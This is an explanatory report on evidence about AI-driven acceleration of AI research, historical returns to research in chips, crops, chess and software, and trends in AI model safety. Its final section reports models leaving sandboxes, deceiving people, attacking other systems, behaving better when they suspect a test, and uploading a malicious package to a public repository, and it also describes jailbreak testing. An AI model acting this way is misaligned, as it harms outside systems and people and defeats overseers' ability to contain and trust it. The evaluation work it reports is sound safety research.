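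The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

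METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about some of them.

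Lorica reports that the acceleration factor estimated from public data varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it has raised the pace by about a third.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, redraws METR's chart and finds that the data also fit a one-off jump followed by a moderately steeper line. The jump coincides with Mythos, a new family of models above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. The distinction affects forecasts, because a company can't keep repeating the gain from a single jump.

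| Calculation | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's jump, then a steeper line | 1.63 times |
| dprkay's jump, with the steeper line starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

Anthropic's unreleased models are important evidence against the view that AI progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this view is reasonable for someone who saw only the public models. The newer internal models lie too high to fit it. But there are only a few of them, and dprkay notes that the error bars are large enough for the apparent change in slope to be noise.

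A steeper line could have causes other than AI. For example, nostalgebraist suggests that each company speeds up when it adopts large-scale reinforcement learning, which is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered more than AI in late 2025. Hiring may also have helped. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. METR's case that AI has since become the main cause depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

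Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

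The result may apply only to tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer or a language model can grade. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that was about to stop further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted that analysis.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would need to be about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

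AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Better methods require both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour. Cotra widens this estimate to four to nine times because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed rises over time, to perhaps ten times by now.

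Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of labour to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside, so people think, read, type and talk ten times as fast. Hiring a team of ten for each researcher could hardly achieve the same effect, because ten people can't complete steps that must be done in order ten times as quickly as one person.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the estimate. This agreement isn't strong support, given how badly the programmers in METR's study misjudged their own speed-up. Scarce compute is also a problem for the estimate. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, even infinite labour would only double the rate at which methods improve, which is less than Cotra's calculation requires. Either compute is less of a bottleneck than these values imply, or something other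 than AI labour caused much of the acceleration.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct measure, the share of AI research that AI performs, and argues that developers should publish it. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

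If that 26% took people no time and nothing else changed, they would finish their work 1.35 times as fast. To work ten times as fast, they would also need AI assistance to speed up the other 74% by a factor of at least 7.4. That is a lot to expect on tasks that AI cannot yet lead, although the 26% share may well have risen between August and October.

### OpenAI's agents at work

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

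AI use has kept growing quickly. At list prices for outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth a day in October. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. But running time doesn't measure research progress, because an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much running time as one that spends eight hours finding a good idea.

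Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimates that the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which ones to delegate. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

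The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the text that agents produced between January and August. According to OpenAI's September report, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded.

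Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report still criticised agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If respondents consider that an even trade, they think 60% of the team with agents would do as well as the whole team without them, which means agents would multiply the output of the remaining people by about 1.7. This is also the users' own estimate, and a hypothetical one, but it is far below 10 or 12.

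### Code and experiments as measures of progress

The amount of code engineers produce has risen much faster than any estimate of overall progress. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as they had before AI tools began writing much of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

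Even if the quality of each line stayed the same, eight times the code need not be worth eight times as much. People tend to write the most useful code first. When code gets cheap, they add charts, tests and small tools that were not worth the effort before. Suppose that a programmer used to write one unit of code a day and now writes eight, and that the value of extra code falls in proportion to the amount already written, so that it is worth half as much after two units and an eighth as much after eight. The total value is then

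1 + ln 8 ≈ 3.1

times what it was. If coding took half of the programmer's working time and the other half goes no faster, a threefold gain in coding makes the whole job only about 1.5 times as fast. These numbers are made up, but they show how an eightfold rise in code could go with a modest rise in research output. A different rule for the value of extra code would give a different answer, so the count of lines can't rule out a large gain either.

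Experiments are closer to the goal of research, but they depend on compute. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot since 2025. A researcher with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size without help from AI.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's November figures are evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. Researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. GPT-6.2 isn't far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, Grendel1209 would expect a very large effect at OpenAI too.

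This is reasonable evidence that experiments, or the compute they need, limit how much agents can help. It is weaker evidence that research hasn't sped up, because a company can learn more from the same number of experiments if it chooses them better, makes them larger or loses fewer runs to bugs. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell unusually quickly in 2026, although accumulated ideas and unused compute may explain that.

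Agents appear to have made it easier for researchers at OpenAI to resolve technical problems. Researchers post fewer requests for technical support in a main internal channel than they used to, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Fewer people come to several teams' sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Troubleshooting can delay a whole project, so speeding it up may be worth more than the hours it saves. OpenAI still expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

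### Real tasks compared with benchmark tasks

Naam uses the success rates from OpenAI and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam converts models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and compares these with the length of real tasks that the same models complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the 80% horizon on real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The benchmark-based figure is therefore 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

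Naam lists three objections from readers: the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and the company data may include impossible tasks.

The conversion from ECI scores seems to inflate the gap. METR's own November estimate of up to 27 hours for public models is for a 50% chance of success. Its 80% horizons have generally been about a fifth as long, so the matching 80% horizon would be up to about five and a half hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times.

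A lead by Anthropic could explain why the gap is larger for the best models than for models OpenAI and Google use themselves, but not the 33- or 41-fold gap that remains when Naam compares the same models.

Differences in who is timed may explain much of the rest. METR's benchmark times mostly come from people who are new to the project, whereas a researcher at OpenAI usually knows the code. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume that familiarity, and the gap between insiders and outsiders is as large as the one between METR's maintainers and contractors, a 12-minute task could take an outsider 1 to 3.5 hours. The messiness of real work probably adds to the difference.

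Impossible tasks affect an 80% horizon because only 20% of tasks can fail at that length. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible as the researcher set them, a perfect agent would complete only 85%. OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks can be used to estimate this effect. The lower rows of the table come from fitting METR's logistic formula to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

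| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon if 15% of tasks were impossible | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. Setting aside 15% of the tasks as impossible doubles the implied horizon to 33 minutes, and setting aside 30% raises it to about 77 minutes. So impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

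Impossible tasks have a larger effect on the growth rate, the more important half of Naam's argument. Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. In the table, it rises by only about a quarter in seven months if every task was possible, but nearly doubles if 15% were impossible. An agent fails impossible tasks however much it improves, so they lower its measured success rate more as it gets better at the other tasks.

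At 50% success, the implied horizon doubles about every five months, which is much closer to the benchmark trend of 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate. All of these figures are based on two success rates a month, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. The estimated growth rates would be too low if researchers began to delegate harder tasks of the same length, and too high if they learned not to delegate unsuitable tasks.

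## Records of past research in chips, crops, chess and software

The figures from AI companies cover a few years at most. Records of research on computer chips, crops and chess programs span decades, which is long enough to compare progress with the effort behind it.

### Research productivity in chips and crops

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat progress in a technology as the product of two factors:

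growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a researcher's wage. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the debate for the OECD, Clancy explains that this is the number of scientists the money could hire if it all went on salaries. The measure therefore also includes spending on equipment and materials.

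Their best-known case is Moore's law in its original sense, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The growth rate stayed at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

An 18-fold rise over 43 years means that effort doubled about every ten years. Each doubling of the transistor count took about 14% more research than the one before, and chips kept doubling on schedule because companies increased their research at that rate. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, and research output is proportional to effort, growth would have slowed to about a quarter of its original rate by 2014. The transistor count would have doubled about ten times instead of about twenty. A chart of transistor counts alone doesn't show whether research is getting harder, because the line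 is equally straight in both cases.

The same figures imply high returns to research. Chips improved by about five doublings for each doubling of research effort, a return of about 5, and a feedback loop needs a return only a little above 1 to accelerate. So returns can stay far above that threshold even when ideas become 18 times harder to find.

Whether crop research has become less productive depends on how we measure progress. In Clancy's example, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. Progress was linear, so the growth rate slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third if we measure progress in percentages, but didn't change if we use bushels. Bloom and colleagues found that yields of the crops they studied kept growing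 only because research on those crops expanded substantially.

### Disputes over what counts as an idea and as effort

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, apply the same point to chips. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also criticize Bloom and colleagues for measuring medical progress in years of life saved but crop yields in percentages, though both rose roughly linearly. If the unit is chosen to make past progress look steady, measured productivity will always fall when the number of researchers rises.

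Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit, so they measure how much research it takes to sustain exponential growth, the kind that has raised living standards for more than a century. If even linear growth requires exponentially growing effort, exponential growth must be getting harder to sustain. Their argument supports that narrower claim well, but it doesn't establish that ideas themselves have become scarcer, which is what many readers take the title to mean.

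The measure of effort is also open to dispute. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate drops from 18-fold to eightfold if they leave out the chip companies' research on things other than semiconductors. Guzey and colleagues then make three further assumptions:

- Half of the remaining research serves other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a fourfold rise.
- The average researcher has become a quarter as productive because the most talented people moved into software, which leaves no rise at all.
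- Older and more bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, so the effort that counts has halved.

They offer this to test how fragile the result is, and think it extremely unlikely that effort stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues answer that dividing by wages already allows for talent, because less able researchers earn less. In any case, a smaller rise in effort implies higher returns. If effort rose only eightfold, chips doubled about seven times for each doubling of effort.

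Bloom and colleagues measure progress in the US economy as a whole by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They find that research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Guzey and colleagues object that total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Total factor productivity therefore depends on much besides technology.

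Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found that national researcher numbers and total factor productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data contain only about as much information on the separate parts of the model as three independent observations. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. It would be strange if research did nothing for productivity, but the evidence that it does has to come from other sources.

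A further objection is that most progress comes from new technologies, as when cars replaced horses, so research as a whole might not get harder even if research on each technology does. Bloom and colleagues tested this with company data, since a company can move to a new technology when the old one stops being profitable. On average, companies needed more and more research for the same percentage growth in sales or market value, and a later study found the same in China and Germany. Sales depend on many things besides research, but Clancy found few exceptions to the general pattern across many kinds of evidence.

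### How algorithms and hardware shared the gains

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records of how fast software improved in six fields, counting chess and Go together as one. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the total.

| Field | Pace of progress | Hardware's share |
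|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 5% to 15% a year in competitions | none, because the hardware was fixed |
| Chess | about 50 Elo points a year for four decades | about half |
| Go | about one stone of handicap a year for three decades | about half |
| Physics simulations | varied | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | unclear |
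| Planning problems with whole-number quantities | speed roughly doubled every year | none, because the hardware was fixed |
| Machine learning | ever smaller gains in percentage accuracy | no estimate |

Most improvements were small and added up to fairly smooth curves over several years. Progress also depended on the size of the problem. In one comparison of SAT solvers, speed improved most on the problems that had taken longest to solve, but got worse on nearly all of those that had taken under a second. Similarly, the Transformer's advantage over older neural networks grows with compute.

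Grace warns that some records exist because someone wanted to show off fast progress. One researcher's selection of SAT problems includes a problem that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Gains were much slower in competitions, where the problems are chosen before anyone knows the results. The records also stop in 2013, before much of the recent progress in machine learning.

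### Fifty rating points a year in chess

Chess shows most clearly how exponential inputs can produce linear results. A chess program looks ahead through a branching tree of moves, and Grace cites an estimate that it needs six times the speed to look one level deeper. In tests from the 1970s, each extra level added around 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. Doubling the speed therefore added about 77 points. If computers doubled in speed every two years, hardware alone would have added about 39 points a year.

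Stronger programs gained less from each extra level. Later estimates of the value of doubling a processor's speed range from almost nothing to 60 points, so the estimate that hardware supplied about half of the improvement is very uncertain. Better software must have supplied much of the rest. On the same hardware, the best program of 2006 was rated about 200 points below a later version of itself.

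A gain of 50 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.33, so the odds against a fixed opponent double every 2.4 years. Over 40 years, the rating rises by 2,000 points and the odds grow to 100,000 to one. (Programs built decades apart rarely play each other, so that figure relies on the Elo formula holding across a long chain of opponents.)

Grace suggests measuring progress in the same units as the inputs to predict whether self-improvement would accelerate. A chess rating is a poor choice because 50 more points do not correspond to any particular amount of research.

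### The search for sudden jumps

Smooth averages could hide occasional leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such leaps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year jump.

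AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke with it. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Ten events produced the 14 jumps that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for example, advanced the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable advanced message speed by about 2,000 years. Grace (2020) counts another five events that caused moderate robust jumps.

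On average, a trend had a large robust jump about once every thousand years, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps.

The study covered two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image recognition competition in 2012, had seemed a likely candidate for such a jump. However, the comparison for AlexNet is weak because it rests on only two earlier years of competition results.

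These results are weak evidence about the kind of jump that matters most in AI. For a chess program improving at 50 points a year, a ten-year jump means gaining 500 points at once. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would raise it from one hour to about 145,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work. The study would not have counted a two-year jump, though it would multiply task length by 11 and be a dramatic event in AI.

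The number of jumps also depends on the curve one expects. The tonnage of British warships jumped ahead of a linear or exponential trend by ten years or more 11 times between 1637 and 1876, but it never jumped that far ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster than any exponential. Someone who extrapolates a superexponential trend as if it were exponential will keep being surprised.

In some fields, a jump marked the start of a faster trend. Superconductors carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. The record temperature at which one works had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. Around the time of a jump in 1987 equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, the rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year. So AI progress need not return to its old pace after a jump, such as the one that may have come with Anthropic's Mythos models.

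### Estimates of returns in older software fields

Erdil and colleagues estimated returns to research in five software fields. Forethought starts its estimate for AI from their figure for image recognition.

| Field | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
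| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers publish the Elo gain from each new version, which Erdil and colleagues converted into the increase in computing power that would bring the same gain. About 99 points are worth a doubling. As the measure of effort, they used the number of tests that the project runs each day to find out whether proposed changes make the engine stronger. (The range in the table is calculated from their standard error of 0.15.)

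A common shortcut for estimating returns to research effort is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model. The shortcut gives too high a figure because it counts all of Stockfish's improvement as the result of growth in testing, when Stockfish would have kept improving for years even with a constant number of tests. The figure of five for chips comes from the same shortcut, so it may also be too high, though even a third of it would be well above 1.

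For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who published on the subject. They started with a range of possible returns from about 0.03 to 37 and narrowed it using that single rate. They had too little data to check whether the model fits.

Such figures are fragile. For SAT, the choice of record alone can move the estimate from above 1 to below it. The estimate of 4.2 assumes that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, based on a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Grace's competition results imply a doubling only every 5 to 14 years, and with those rates the shortcut gives returns of about 0.6 to 1.7. The competitions cover only 2007 to 2011, so they don't refute the higher figure.

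### Where the comparison with AI research breaks down

As in the older fields, AI research's inputs have grown exponentially, its hardware and software have improved together, and its results rise in a straight line on many scales. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives most weight to Stockfish and concludes that the estimates are consistent with a self-sustaining software explosion but are not strong evidence for one. Like Forethought, it suggests that returns would be lower if the supply of chips were fixed.

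The older records also measure different kinds of efficiency. The image-recognition figure measures how much compute training takes, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a program needs. A feedback loop depends more directly on how efficiently a finished AI system can do research, and nobody has a comparable record of that.

The largest difference from AI is that better chips, corn and chess engines did not do the research on their successors. Returns of about five never set off an explosion in chips because more transistors did not automatically bring more chip researchers, and people had to decide to spend more. Better AI software could itself increase the research effort, and Grace argued in 2013 that this makes past rates of progress a weak guide to what follows human-level AI. The relation between effort and results could still hold for AI.

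Erdil and colleagues' estimates for Stockfish indicate how much this changes. Suppose the first doubling in efficiency takes a year. If the number of tests stays constant, each doubling takes 39% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 67 years. If every doubling also doubled the number of tests, each would take only 6% longer than the last, and ten would take 13 years. Progress would still slow, since returns are below 1, but so gradually that for a decade it would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

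This calculation counts tests, though, and an AI company may not have the chips to run more of them. Stockfish's developers can also test a change by having the engine play against itself, whereas what works in a small AI experiment does not always work in a large model.

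## Whether AI models have become safer over time

AI models have become safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to trick some models into helping with biological misuse, and Anthropic's newest models try to break out of restricted computer systems less often than its older ones. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a model that behaved worse than its predecessor in some tests. Most of these tests cover only a few generations of models, and the tests don't share a common scale.

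### Why safety is harder to chart than capability

As a model gains abilities, it can do harm in new ways. If a model can't hack into a website, its developers have little reason to test whether it would. Before 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution among the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 faced such an exercise in an environment mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

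Tests also go out of date. People wrote ANLI, a set of language puzzles, to fool the best models of the time. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) points out that ANLI may once have measured a weakness separate from general ability, but that results on it now mostly reflect general ability.

Models may also notice that they are in a test. In one experiment by Anthropic, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real, so its test results could make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's 2026 hacking tests may instead make Mythos 5 look less safe than it is, because whenever it did something severely harmful in them, it had described at least part of the situation as fake. It might behave better if it thought everything was real, though it had also called the real internet a simulation while attacking it.

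### The safetywashing test

A safety gain is more than a capability gain if a model behaves more safely than we would expect from its general capability alone. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing", and tested which safety benchmarks allow it.

Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 capability benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

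| Benchmark or measure | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating social groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Calibration error | stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
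| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to get round the refusal | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it studied closely tracked general capability. A developer could raise its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a larger model. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more reliable, but its higher score would not be evidence that safety techniques had improved. More capable models scored worse on sycophancy and had more dangerous knowledge, so progress on those problems requires safety techniques that outweigh the effect of capability.

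The choice of formula can make a capability gain look like a safety gain. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure of error in such predictions, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second because it also improves with accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among language models, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration alone.

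The study compares different models and does not track safety over time. Its correlations could change if companies trained their models differently. For example, if every company worked hardest on safeguards for its most capable models, resistance to jailbreaks would start to rise with capability.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, made a similar comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025. Scores on a set of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. The comparison supports Ren and colleagues' result for jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether sycophancy still gets worse as models become more capable.

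### Resistance to attack

Models don't automatically become more resistant to attack as they become more capable, so gains in resistance are better evidence of progress in safety techniques. But the evidence of such gains is limited.

UK AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests related to biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. If the time rose by the same amount over the next six months, it would reach about 14 hours, whereas if it rose by the same factor, it would reach about 300 hours. Two measurements aren't enough to determine which is more likely.

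UK AISI's results may not represent a trend. It found that some very recent models could still be jailbroken with simple, widely available attacks, so part of the difference between models may come from which company built them. Safeguards had improved much less outside biology and for open-weight models, whose users can easily remove them. The institute has also found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its results are good evidence that determined companies can make jailbreaks much harder to find, but not that models in general are becoming more secure at any particular rate.

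According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even in long interactions, so at least one company has continued to improve its safeguards in 2026.

### Misbehaviour in successive Claude models

Models can also do harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to assess such behaviour in detail, so the record covers only about a year and a half, and the tests have changed during that time. The best comparisons come from running the same test on old and new models, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

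In one test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, but the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another organisation's system or deceiving a person. Another test gave the model coding tasks it could not complete without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

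| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Each new Opus model tried to leave the sandbox less often than the last, and the drops got larger. But in the hacking test, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.6, so whether the Opus models became safer depends on the test. Four versions are too few to establish the shape of a trend, and in 150 runs, chance alone can move a rate of about 30% by seven percentage points in either direction.

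The absolute rates are hard to interpret. An AI auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often ordinary users give models impossible tasks like these.

Mythos 5 was far more dangerous than earlier results suggested. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, gives rates of destructive behaviour in coding work of 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6 and 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview. Extrapolating from those figures would have predicted that the next Mythos model would be safer still.

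Anthropic found a similar reversal in biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 averaged about 4.5 to 5.9. Mythos Preview scored about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

Anthropic wasn't closely tracking biased reasoning while it trained these models, so the improvement probably didn't come from training for this test. But Anthropic built the test from scenarios in which Mythos 5 and other existing models had reasoned badly. A new model with different weaknesses could therefore look safer than it is.

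Anthropic thinks better training explains much of the recent improvement. It has tried to remove training tasks that reward cheating, and found that adding more training in good behaviour reduces biased reasoning. It also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat. That version attacked a simulated company in 38% of runs, whereas none of the eight ordinary models did. These experiments are good evidence that training can make models safer or more dangerous, though Anthropic still doesn't know why Mythos 5 turned out so badly.

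### Cancelled releases and real incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported its own actions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than previous models.

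The cancellation is evidence that safety can get worse from one version to the next, but also that tests can catch the problem before release. Such cancellations also make charts of released models harder to interpret, because if companies withhold their worst models, the released ones will seem to improve more steadily than the training methods behind them do.

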